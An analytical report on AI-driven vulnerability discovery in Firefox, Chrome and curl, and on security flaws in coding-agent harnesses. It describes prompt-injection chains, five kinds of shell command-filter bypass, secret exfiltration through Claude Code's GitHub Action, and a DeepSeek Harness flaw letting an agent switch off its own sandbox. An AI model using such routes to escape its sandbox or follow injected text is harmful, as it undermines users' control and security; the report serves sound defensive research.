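Escapes continued after rebuilding, but on a smaller surface, where they seem to be much rarer. According to Yibelo, Vercel's $1 million challenge produced only one finding that the company rated Critical. In 2026 researchers found about a dozen ways out of vm2, a free library with no comparable prize. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how many hours people spent on either, and AIR announced its network flaw six weeks after the challenge closed. But it's hard to explain why researchers found so many more escapes where there was less money to win, unless the microVM is the stronger barrier.

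Patching also works better after a rebuild. vm2's maintainers have to keep finding new routes between objects, while a fix to Linux's networking code protects every sandbox that adopts it. Google could also remove a renderer's access to a whole part of the kernel, because web pages could work without it.

Makers of coding agents can't shrink the attack surface as far as browser makers can. A web page doesn't need to leave programs on the user's computer, so Chrome can keep the page's code confined permanently. But a coding agent is meant to produce software that the programmer will eventually run, often outside the sandbox and with full access to their files. Better sandboxes can stop other programs from running that software automatically, but somebody still has to check or confine it before the programmer runs it.

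## Are browsers and curl running out of vulnerabilities?

Developers had been patching several of the world's best-maintained programs for decades when, within a few months in 2026, AI models made the code much easier to search for flaws. This was close to an experiment on whether a program's flaws run out. If the supply is limited, as Holley argues, the number of fixes should jump and then fall as the old flaws are used up. If the supply is very large, or if each new model can find flaws that the last one couldn't, the number should stay high or keep jumping.

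Security fixes jumped in Firefox and Google's Chrome, and security reports jumped in curl, a widely used tool and code library for transferring data over networks. None of the three projects' records shows a clear fall yet.

### Firefox's jump

Mozilla's monthly chart, which covers flaws of every severity from every source, shows 258 security fixes in 2025, with between 17 and 31 each month. The count was 25 in January 2026, then rose to 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla fixed more flaws in April alone than in all of 2025.

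Mozilla also broke down the April fixes by category. The figures for three categories are approximate because Mozilla split one group of 111 only "roughly" into thirds.

| How people found the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's own search system | about 37 |
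| Fuzzing and other older methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's AI searches account for about 345 of the 423 fixes, or 82%. But the remaining 78 or so would still have made April a record month, at more than three times the 2025 monthly average. Outside reports alone came to almost twice that average. Mozilla says these reports had increased significantly in the months before, and many of the people sending them were probably using AI too.

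Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally bases this rating on how the program crashes, without trying to build a working attack. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence, so one high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer.

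April's total also overstates how fast Mozilla was finding flaws. Its team had been searching with AI since February, and Firefox 150 included the results of a whole evaluation at once. Mozilla averaged about 187 fixes a month from February through April.

### What the later counts measure

After April, the main record is the vulnerability list Mozilla publishes with each release. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 153* (Mozilla, 2026) lists 63 CVEs, and *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154* (Mozilla, 2026) lists 58. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reports 76 for the late September release. *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026) reports 167 for Firefox 159, and *Релиз Firefox 161* (OpenNET, 2026) reports 110 for Firefox 161.

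| Release | Date in 2026 | Weeks since the previous version | Vulnerabilities listed | How Mozilla counted its own finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 21 July | 5 | 63 | Three bundles |
| 154 | 18 August | 4 | 58 | Four bundles |
| 157 | Late September | 2 | 76 | Probably still in bundles |
| 159 | 27 October | 2 | 167 | One entry per flaw |
| 161 | 24 November | 2 | 110 | One entry per flaw |

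During the period this series covers, Mozilla switched from bundling its own finds under shared CVEs to listing them separately, so the autumn rise doesn't by itself show that Firefox was getting much worse. Mozilla announced the change in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). In Firefox 150, three bundles had covered 316 flaws. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer, Mozilla made the switch because it expects the CVE Program's numbering rules to change.

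The new counting method could explain the whole rise from 58 to 167. Firefox 154 had 54 individual entries and four bundles of unstated size. If the bundles held 113 flaws in total, or about 28 each, Firefox 154 fixed as many flaws as Firefox 159. If they held 70 each, Firefox 154 fixed twice as many, and the weekly pace was the same, because it came after four weeks and Firefox 159 after two. Either size is plausible, since the bundles in Firefox 150 averaged 105 flaws.

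Counts of high-severity flaws have the same problem. Antipov (2026), in *Firefox получил огромный пакет безопасности*, reports almost 30 in the mid-September release, while Security NEXT reports 108 in Firefox 159 six weeks later. Much of that increase could have come from splitting up the bundles.

The count of outside reports is less affected because Mozilla already gave most of them their own CVEs, so it can be compared across the spring and summer. Firefox 153 and 154 each fixed about 12 outside reports (entries not credited to Mozilla's own staff) per week since the previous version. The April figure was nine or ten a week, and in 2025 Mozilla fixed about five flaws a week from all sources combined. By August, outside researchers showed no sign of running out of flaws to report, although more of them may have been looking.

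### Is the number of fixes falling?

The figures for Firefox 159 and 161 are roughly comparable to Mozilla's April total because both count individual flaws. Firefox 159's 167 fixes in two weeks work out to about 360 a month, and Firefox 161's 110 to about 240. Small updates between the main versions add little. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), for example, lists only two flaws.

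The two releases average about 300 fixes a month, which is below April's 423 but above the February to April average of 187. Whether fixes have fallen since the spring depends on how many of April's fixes belong to the earlier months. Firefox 161 had a third fewer fixes than Firefox 159, but the number could easily vary that much between releases.

The simple equation shows roughly how far the number of fixes should fall. Suppose that Firefox's developers add about 21.5 flaws a month, the average number they fixed in 2025, and that April's 423 fixes reflected the true monthly pace at the start of the clear-out. If AI tools could find 20% of the remaining flaws each month, as in the earlier examples, Firefox 159 should have had about 65 fixes and Firefox 161 about 55. The actual numbers were two to two and a half times as high.

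So any decline is slower than in those examples. Fitting the equation to Firefox 161 implies that Mozilla's tools find about 9% of the flaws each month and that Firefox had about 5,000 flaws in April. Fitting it to Firefox 159 implies 3% a month and about 16,000 flaws. Neither estimate is reliable, because two releases a month apart give such different answers. But a program with only a few hundred flaws left in April would not fit the autumn numbers unless developers were adding new flaws much faster than the calculation assumes.

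All these figures count fixes, which can lag behind discoveries. Mozilla numbers bug reports in the order people file them, and the reports behind Firefox's April fixes had numbers up to about 2,030,000. In October, Firefox 158 fixed a sandbox escape numbered 2,040,905 alongside bugs numbered above 2,074,000, so the sandbox escape was probably reported around June. If many reports wait that long, the number of fixes could stay steady while new discoveries fall or the backlog of unfixed reports grows.

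Mozilla has needed a lot of labour to keep up, with more than 100 people contributing code to the spring effort. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report citing foreign press coverage, says that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, compared with about 10% a year earlier. If the figures are right and the team is about the same size, Mozilla has multiplied its fixes by about 14 with less than three times the effort. AI may be saving time on each flaw, since Mozilla's system supplies a test case that reproduces it. But no team can let security take up a growing share of its work for long, so fixes could plateau even while many flaws remain.

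### Does each new model restart the rise?

The jumps in Firefox's record closely followed new AI models: Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated them high severity and OpenAI sent suggested fixes with them.

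Those 81 flaws show that the spring search had not found everything. They may also be a sign of progress, because Mythos Preview had found 180 high-severity flaws in its first batch, more than twice as many. If GPT-6 Cyber is the stronger model, its lower count may mean that fewer flaws were left to find. But OpenAI may have searched less of the browser or spent less money on the search. The flaws were also reportedly found since April, so some may have been found while Mozilla's own search was still under way, rather than missed by it.

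Credits to outside researchers suggest the opposite. Mozilla credits Amy Burnett, an OpenAI researcher, with three flaws in Firefox 153, five in Firefox 154 and at least six in Firefox 158. The numbers are small, and Mozilla doesn't record which tools Burnett used, but a researcher with access to advanced AI was finding more flaws in October than in July.

Mozilla could keep finding flaws even without better models. In May, it was still using human judgement and automatic signals to choose which files and functions its AI searched, so the same model could go on finding old flaws for months in files it hadn't searched. Some of the flaws must also be in new code, since Firefox's developers add features in every release.

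Mozilla could separate these causes by rerunning the April version of Mythos Preview on the files it searched then, with the same budget. If the rerun found almost nothing, that spring's fixes had removed nearly all the flaws that model could find there. A newer model could then search the same files, and any old flaws it found would be ones that only a better model could find. The number of those flaws would directly test Holley's belief that there is no deeper layer of flaws.

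Mozilla's description of its system suggests that each model upgrade will bring at least a small rise in the number of flaws found. A better model improves every stage: spotting a possible flaw, writing a test case to prove it, and explaining the consequences to the developer fixing it. The next upgrade would therefore confirm some flaws that an earlier model suspected but couldn't prove, even if they were no harder to spot than those already found.

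### Chrome

Chrome also had a record number of fixes in 2026. According to 何, Google fixed 429 vulnerabilities in June, almost the same as Mozilla's April total. Because Chrome is a separate program, its similar jump makes it less likely that a peculiarity of Mozilla's code caused the jump in Firefox fixes.

The autumn figures are much smaller, but each covers a single update, and Google often releases several in a month. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that updates to the two browsers at the end of September fixed more than 100 vulnerabilities. Firefox accounted for 76 of them, so at least 25 were in Chrome. A month later, Arghire reports, Google fixed 52 in an update to Chrome 156, including four it rated critical.

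An update with 52 fixes doesn't show whether the monthly total has fallen since June. Comparing Chrome's total with Firefox's isn't a reliable way to judge which is more secure, because software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves, and Mozilla points out that some browser makers don't. A browser maker could therefore halve its published count while fixing just as many flaws.

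### Stenberg's age test

Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, has suggested looking at the age of newly reported flaws, as well as their number, to tell whether a program is running out of them. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (daniel.haxx.se, 30 April 2026), he argues that once tools can find almost every flaw, the only ones left to report will be those that developers have just added, so the age of newly reported flaws should fall towards zero. The curl project can check this because it records how long each vulnerability had been in the code before somebody reported it.

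Stenberg found that the average and median ages had not begun to fall, and neither had the rate at which curl's developers were fixing bugs of all kinds. He concluded, "We are not close", but warned that a single project is weak evidence.

The result is weaker still because of when he looked. By Stenberg's account, the wave of good AI-assisted reports reached curl only in March 2026. A better tool first finds flaws that have been there for years, so the ages of reported flaws should stay high at first even if the tool will eventually find everything. The simple equation shows how long this could last. The table adds ages to the earlier example, in which a new tool raises the share of flaws found each month from 2% to 20%.

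| Months after the tools improve | Discoveries per month | Average age of the flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 19 | 3.8 years |
| 12 | 9 | 2.7 years |
| 24 | 5 | 10 months |
| Long run | 5 | 5 months |

After six months, discoveries have fallen by more than 60%, but the average age has fallen by less than a tenth. The remaining old flaws are six months older, which offsets most of the effect of finding so many of them. A project clearing its backlog this quickly would have failed Stenberg's test in its second month and could still appear to be failing at the end of the year.

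Stenberg's graph makes any change harder to see because it plots the average age of all vulnerabilities ever reported in curl. There were 188 of these after version 8.20.0 came out at the end of April, and that release fixed eight. Even if all eight had been brand new, they would have lowered the average by only about 4%. A graph of only each year's reports would show changes much sooner.

If the reported flaws did get younger, that would be better evidence that vulnerabilities are running out than a fall in their number. Researchers who lose interest in curl will report fewer flaws, but the ones they do report won't be any younger. The ages could also fall if people searched only recent changes, for example because developers had started to scan every patch. Old flaws would then remain in the code unreported.

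### Reports to curl

The other evidence from curl suggested in April that the rise would continue. In posts on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reports that people were sending security reports about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled. He estimated that curl might publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had published 188 in about 29 years, so that would be more than seven times its yearly average.

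Money doesn't explain the increase. In February the project closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reports, because so many reports were worthless AI-generated text. Reports kept coming, and they were much better. About 15% or 16% identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of bad reports. More of the rest identified ordinary bugs.

A steady success rate with twice as many reports means twice as many vulnerabilities found. If curl were close to running out, a growing share of the reports should have been false alarms or repeats of known flaws. Stenberg does mention a new kind of duplicate, in which different people send very detailed reports of the same problem. This could happen because few flaws are left to find, but also because people are using the same few AI models, which would tend to find the same flaws.

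Curl's developers are also removing code, which removes any undiscovered flaws in it. Version 8.20.0 dropped support for one old network protocol, RTMP, and turned off two others, SMB and NTLM, by default. The project plans to remove SMB and NTLM completely, along with some of its own encryption code. Firefox can't remove features as easily because websites depend on them.

Stenberg doesn't know when the rise will end. He passes on a suggestion that AI search may level off within a few years, as fuzzing did, but he notes that the tools are still improving and that curl's developers keep adding flaws as they fix bugs and write new features.

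### How old are the flaws people are finding now?

Stenberg informally asked other open-source developers whether they were seeing the same jump, and people from 27 more projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Python and Git. The team that included NIST researchers found a surge in decade-old bugs, so software in general was probably still in the early stage of Stenberg's test, when the flaws people find get older as tools improve.

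Firefox's advisories allow a rough version of the same test. Mozilla still provides security fixes, but few new features, for some old versions, including Firefox 115 from 2023. When Mozilla bundled flaws it had found itself, it sorted them by which of these versions they affected. In both July and August, one bundle consisted of flaws already in Firefox 115, so Mozilla was still finding flaws at least three years old several months after its first big search.

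The August list also had a bundle of flaws that Mozilla listed as affecting Firefox 153, released in July 2026, but not Firefox 140, released in 2025. Developers had probably introduced most of these within about a year. AI search was therefore finding recent mistakes as well as the backlog of older ones, but the proportion of each is unknown because the bundles' sizes aren't public.

Since October, it has been easier to measure what share of the flaws fixed in Firefox are old, because Mozilla now lists each memory flaw separately. On 24 November, Mozilla published separate lists for Firefox 161 and for an update to Firefox 115. Flaws on both lists are at least three years old, because Firefox 115 dates from 2023. If their share fell steadily with each release while Mozilla kept searching old code as hard as before, Firefox's old flaws would be running out, even if the total number of fixes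 stayed high. The share would slightly understate how many flaws are old, because Mozilla may not fix every minor flaw in Firefox 115.

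## What the advisory histories of agent harnesses show

Firefox and curl had decades of vulnerability reports before people began using AI to find flaws in them, but agent harnesses have very little history. Claude Code got its first CVE in June 2025, and DeepSeek's harness was only a few weeks old when researchers found a critical flaw in it in August 2026. These records show which kinds of flaws people find and whether the same kinds come back after a fix, but they are too short to show whether flaws are running out.

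### Claude Code's first year of CVEs

The tracker page *claude-code* lists 29 CVEs published between June 2025 and June 2026. The table groups them by cause, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| Cause | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a shell command by its text | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Acting on a project's files before the user has agreed to trust the project | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
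| Mishandling file paths and links, including sandbox escapes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Contacting websites without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 29 |

The second row concerns the prompt that asks users whether they trust a project when they first open it in Claude Code. In seven cases, something in the project could take effect before the user answered. For example, a settings file in the project could switch Claude Code to a mode that skips approval prompts. The "other" row covers unrelated mistakes, such as an insecure temporary file, and includes two flaws in Claude Desktop, a separate program.

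After the first quarter, the totals are 6, 5, 9 and 8, which is too little variation to show a trend. The totals also date each flaw by when Anthropic published it, which can be long after the fix. Seven of the nine CVEs from early 2026 were published on two days in February. vuln.today's *Claude Code* shows that Anthropic fixed one of those seven in version 1.0.111, the same version that fixed a flaw it had published four months earlier.

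Trackers list different numbers of CVEs. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* also has 29, but vuln.today has 25, *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* has 34 and *claude_code* has 52. The list of 29 omits three that vuln.today includes. Phoenix Security, which found those three, explains in *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) that they share one root cause: Claude Code passed outside text to the shell without cleaning it first. Adding them would raise the last quarter's total from 8 to 11, even though a single change might fix all three.

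A count of CVEs can also be too low. Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* describes eight ways one researcher found to run commands without approval, all of which bypassed a blocklist meant to keep "read-only" commands harmless. That is almost as many as the nine CVEs in the first row.

How often a flaw came back after a fix depends on how broadly one defines its cause. If each of the first four rows counts as a single cause, 20 of the 29 CVEs followed an earlier one with the same cause. Under a much narrower definition, there are only two clear repeats. The first began in October 2025, when Anthropic published a flaw that let Claude Code read a forbidden file through a link pointing to it. In February 2026 it published another with almost the same description. The second repeat was a pair of flaws in how Claude Code checked the same text-editing command, published three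 months apart.

Anthropic fixed two flaws involving Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, in the same release. Their CVEs came out in September and November 2025, but they aren't a third repeat, because the second doesn't show that the first fix failed.

### Flaws that never get a CVE

Most of the flaws that researchers report in coding agents don't seem to get a CVE. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, describe more than 81 reports they made to the makers of coding agents, which led to 18 CVEs, including some not yet public. Both work for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their figures for four well-known harnesses are:

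| Harness | Flaws reported | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |

The flaws this team found in Codex and Gemini CLI received no CVEs, so a count of CVEs would miss them. If all reports about Claude Code led to CVEs at the same rate as this team's, Claude Code's 29 CVEs would represent about 135 reports. That is only a rough estimate, since different researchers sometimes report the same flaw and Anthropic may have treated other reports differently.

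Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most of the big makers fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. Amazon did the same with a serious flaw in Kiro, its coding agent, releasing a fix on 3 April 2026 but not publishing the CVE until 22 July, 110 days later.

The number of reports also depends on who is looking for flaws. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman earned around $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. Such payments give researchers a reason to concentrate on those companies. Phoenix Security says a leak of Claude Code led it to the three flaws it found. So reports could jump after a new bounty or a leak, even if the code was no worse.

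Gemini CLI has no CVEs in the table, but it had a flaw that came back after a fix. On Windows, a bug made Google's harness always use cmd, an older shell, and check only the start of a command, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one. After Google's first fix, the harness split text for PowerShell, a newer Windows shell, into separate commands and checked each one. But PowerShell is also a full programming language, and it can run code in ways that don't count as commands. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman used one of these to get past the new check. The two bypasses used different methods and shells, but both were possible because Gemini CLI relied on a command's text to predict what the shell would do.

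Another of their findings shows how a new defence can create new flaws. Commands in a sandbox can create a link to a file outside it but can't write through that link. The agent's own file-editing tool can write through links, because it runs outside the sandbox, but it can't create them. Each restriction works on its own, but an attacker who controls both the commands and the tool can write to files outside the project. Before agents had sandboxes, this wasn't a security problem, because there was no boundary to cross. This flaw became one of Claude Code's CVEs in April 2026.

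The same mistakes turn up in many products. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found each type of flaw they describe in numerous agents. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the security company Wiz found the same flaw in six coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. When different companies independently make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be the usual way of building these tools than one careless team.

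### Three rounds with Claude Code's GitHub Action

Claude Code's GitHub Action runs the harness automatically on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone can start it just by mentioning Claude in a bug report. Nobody is there to approve each step, so Anthropic has to decide in advance what is safe. Elad Meged of the security company Novee showed three times in about three months that an outsider could use it to steal a project's secret keys. Notes on his August 2026 talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe what happened:

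| Round | What Anthropic had treated as safe | Why it wasn't safe | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version-control command that had passed 23 checks | The command had an option that could start another program | Removed most shell commands from the Action |
| 2 | More than 40 commands that only read files | A second list was meant to keep these commands inside the project folder, but some were missing from it | Stopped the Action from publishing what the commands had read |
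| 3 | About 98 websites that the harness could contact without asking | Requests to one of the sites left public traces that could carry information out | Fixed it in a new version of Claude Code |

Round 1 came from what one program does with its options, while round 2 came from a mismatch between two lists.

Rounds 2 and 3, however, are a clear case of enumerative patching, because both relied on the same unfixed flaw: the agent could read files outside the project. After the second report, Anthropic said it had not tried to prevent this, though it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged then showed one. Anthropic blocked it but still let the agent read the files, so Meged only had to find another way to get data out.

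All three rounds happened because one part of the harness labelled something "safe" and another part relied on that label. To find such flaws, Meged recommends listing everything the harness labels safe and checking what each label allows. The number of labels is finite, so Anthropic could in principle check them all. But whether a label is right depends on programs and websites that other people control, and a command that is safe today may gain a dangerous option in its next version.

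Only the last round of patching led to a CVE. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic issued multiple patches before assigning CVE-2026-54316. Version 2.1.163 contains the fix (MITRE, *CVE-2026-54316*, 2026). The CVE dates from late June, so at least one of the earlier rounds probably took place that spring, the quarter in which Claude Code had no CVEs for judging commands by their text. The lack of CVEs that quarter may therefore reflect how Anthropic assigns them more than any improvement in its command checks.

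Meged also broke into the automated systems that Google and OpenAI use for their own projects, and both companies made larger changes. Google had kept its secret keys out of the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from the process that started it. Google rated the flaw 10, the maximum severity score, and changed which projects Gemini CLI trusts when no human is present. OpenAI ran two agents in the same folder, so an outsider could use the weaker one to write instructions that the more powerful one would follow. OpenAI gave the agents separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only.

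### Did Cursor patch one flaw three times?

Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells automated code review, claims that Cursor fixed "the same underlying flaw" three times in 2026. The descriptions in the post don't support this:

| CVE | What failed |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31854 | The list of approved commands, which instructions on a website could bypass |
| CVE-2026-26268 | The protection of project files: Git ran a script that an attacker had planted |
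| CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549 | The sandbox around the agent's commands |

All of these attacks begin when the model reads an outsider's text and end with the outsider's commands running on the user's computer, but they exploit three separate classes of flaw. A perfect list of approved commands would not have stopped the second attack, because the agent was allowed to use Git. Protecting the scripts that Git runs would not have repaired the sandbox. Cursor's developers could have fixed each flaw properly and still had to deal with the next.

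Hyrax has better evidence for its claim that the flaws share a design problem. It cites the security company AppSentinels, which found the same sequence in at least eight coding tools: a model treats outside text as an instruction, changes a configuration file, and so weakens a safeguard. Each step uses a feature that works as intended. Cursor's patches removed particular ways of exploiting this sequence, but the agent still read untrusted text and could act on it.

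Cursor may be a better example of a repeat failure. One of the sandbox escapes that Cohen and colleagues published in July let Cursor's agent tamper with the files Git uses. Unless this was the same flaw as CVE-2026-26268, Cursor's protection of those files failed twice. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also reported eight file-access flaws in Cursor, more than in any other product they tested.

### DeepSeek Harness and agents that can change their own limits

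DeepSeek Harness is an open-source coding harness from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Within weeks of its release in August 2026, more than 215,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) it. Its sandbox stopped the agent's commands from writing outside the project folder. It also had a control interface on the same computer, and anyone who could reach that interface could change the agent's settings.

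The agent could reach that interface from inside the sandbox and use it to switch the sandbox off. It didn't need the user's permission, because the harness required approval only when a command requested extra access, not when something changed the settings directly. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that OX Security, which found the flaw, tested it by starting two sessions with identical settings and using the interface to switch off the sandbox in one. Only that session could then write outside the project folder.

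Reports differ on which version contains the fix. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) gives it as 0.1.2-alpha.1, released on 27 August, and the company confirmed three days later that this version was safe. The official notice, VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing*, gives the same version. The Hacker News says the fixed releases on npm, a service for distributing JavaScript software, start at 0.1.2-alpha.2. Both could be right if DeepSeek released 0.1.2-alpha.1 elsewhere but not on npm. The later number is the safer guide for anyone installing from npm.

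The interface trusted requests based on an address the sender supplied, instead of checking their actual origin. That is an ordinary coding error that a proper check fixes. But DeepSeek had also chosen to put the sandbox's controls where sandboxed commands could reach them, so one failed check was enough to remove the sandbox.

Other harnesses have also kept controls where the agent can change them. Kiro's agent could rewrite the file that controls which outside programs it runs. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code's sandbox protected one settings file but left another unprotected if it didn't exist yet. A command could then create that file and add instructions that would later run outside the sandbox. Moving all the controls somewhere the agent's commands can't reach would prevent this whole class of flaw.

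### GuardFall

The most direct test of command filters is a survey of 11 open-source agents by the security company Adversa AI. In *GuardFall*, Ben Simon (2026) explains that these filters check the text of a command before the shell processes it. The shell then removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any nested commands. The resulting command can be very different from the text the filter approved.

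Ben Simon tested five kinds of bypass:

- quotation marks that hide a command's name until the shell removes them
- variables that the shell turns into part of the command
- a smaller command hidden inside a harmless-looking one
- encoded text that one program decodes and passes to another to run
- a dangerous option of a program that is normally safe

He copied the filter out of each agent that had one and ran it on up to 23 examples. He then attacked ten of the agents for real, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and instructions hidden in files or tool results. Ten of the 11 agents failed, but not all for the same reason:

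| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Almost every bypass worked |
| Filter that first splits the text into words, as a shell does | Cline, Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 worked |
| No filter, only a human who approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
| Sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Safe by default, but no protection if the user turns the sandbox off |
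| Filter that asks the user when it is unsure | Continue | No bypass ran without approval in the default mode |

Only five of the ten agents had filters that failed, so headlines such as SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) make the result sound more uniform than it was. Cline belongs to two groups because it has an optional filter but none by default. OpenHands and SWE-agent passed in their normal settings, which is good evidence that sandboxes help.

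The attacks also worked only if the model followed the hidden instructions and the harness ran the command without asking anyone. Claude refused when Ben Simon asked it directly to run a destructive command, but often complied when the same command looked like a routine part of the project. Many people turn on automatic approval, and automated systems usually have nobody to ask.

### Why a denylist has no fixed number of flaws

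A denylist is hard to write because it must block every dangerous command while still allowing the useful ones. The fact that there are infinitely many ways to write a dangerous command doesn't by itself prove that a denylist must fail, since one rule can block infinitely many commands. A filter could even block every command, but the agent would then be useless.

A perfect filter would block every shell command that does something the user wants to forbid and allow all others. But a shell is a full programming language, and Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can work out what every possible program will do. Every filter must therefore allow some dangerous commands, block some harmless ones, or both.

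A denylist allows whatever its rules don't cover, so it tends to let through actions it should block. However many rules the maintainer adds, unlimited bypasses remain. How quickly people find bypasses therefore depends on how hard they look and how hard the remaining ones are to find, not on how many are left.

Patching could still reduce the risk, even if the number of bypasses stayed unlimited, by making the remaining ones so hard to find that few attackers would bother. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Hermes had about 30 rules, and all five kinds of bypass worked against it. Anthropic had 23 checks in its GitHub Action, and Meged got past them by reading the manual for a permitted command.

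A command's text may also not contain the dangerous action. In one of Ben Simon's tests, the agent ran a standard command for testing a project, but the attacker had changed the separate file that defined what the command would do. No check of the command's text alone could have detected this, because an honest programmer would have typed the same command.

### What Continue did differently

Continue is an open-source assistant that runs inside a code editor. Its filter also checks text, but it first splits the command into words, much as the shell does. It checks commands inside other commands and treats the whole as at least as dangerous as its most dangerous part. If a command contains a variable or sends text to a program that could run it, Continue asks the user. It always blocks a short list of destructive commands.

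When Continue can't determine whether a command is safe, it asks the user for approval, whereas a simple denylist lets the command through. Continue therefore stops more harmless commands but lets fewer dangerous ones through. None of the 21 bypasses that Ben Simon tried on the filter got through without a request for approval. In live tests of the default mode, Continue blocked or requested approval for all 24 attacks.

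Cline gives a cleaner comparison because Ben Simon tested the same filter in two settings. With only a denylist, 8 of 13 bypasses worked. When he added a list of approved commands, only 2 did. An allowlist can therefore stop more bypasses, though not all, even when it judges commands by their text.

Ben Simon calls Continue's design "sound", which is too strong, since he acknowledges that it can miss a command hidden inside quotation marks and many dangerous options of ordinary programs. Continue's developers could eventually close the first gap by correctly implementing the shell's finite set of published rules for quotation marks. But a list of dangerous options would never be complete, because programmers can install any number of programs, each with its own options.

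The bigger problem is that Continue asks for approval too often. It stops many harmless commands because they use variables, and people who get tired of this can turn on automatic approval in the command-line version. When Ben Simon did so, 18 of the 24 attacks ran or would have run. In that mode, Continue had gone back to relying on a list of forbidden commands, which blocked only the other six.

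### Are these just ordinary software flaws?

Records from the wider world of AI software suggest that most of its flaws are familiar ones. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. They found no new kind of coding weakness. These were the most common:

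| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Running outside text as program code | 24 |
| Command injection, general | 22 |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 22 |
| Command injection, operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 |
| Reaching files outside a permitted folder | 18 |

Unsafe loading of stored data caused jackson-databind's long series of CVEs. About a fifth of the flaws Shifat and colleagues studied had no fix when they collected their data, so even ordinary patching was incomplete.

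The study offers only limited reassurance about harnesses. Advisories classify flaws using labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, so a new kind of flaw would probably still be given an existing label. Many of the 133 software packages in the study also aren't harnesses. Some are programs for running models, others are databases for storing text, and 33 had little to do with language models.

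Shifat and colleagues then examined how an attack would work in a random sample of 100 advisories, using a separate list of risks specific to language models. Prompt injection played a part in 18, and 20 involved a model with too much freedom to act. Ten involved both. In these cases, the coding mistake might be of a type known for decades, but an attacker could reach it by writing text for a model to read.

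Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, distinguished more sharply between attacks that need the model and attacks that don't. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and kept 116 that they judged relevant. Of these, 75 could be exploited without the model doing anything, and 41 could not. An early example of the second kind was a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. LangChain asked a model to turn a maths problem into code and then ran the code, so anyone who could influence the model's answer could run their own code.

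Flaws that involve the model were rarer but more serious. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical. They may also be harder to patch. AI agents fixed them less often than the other kinds, and most of the agents' patches for them either stopped the attack or kept the software working, but not both.

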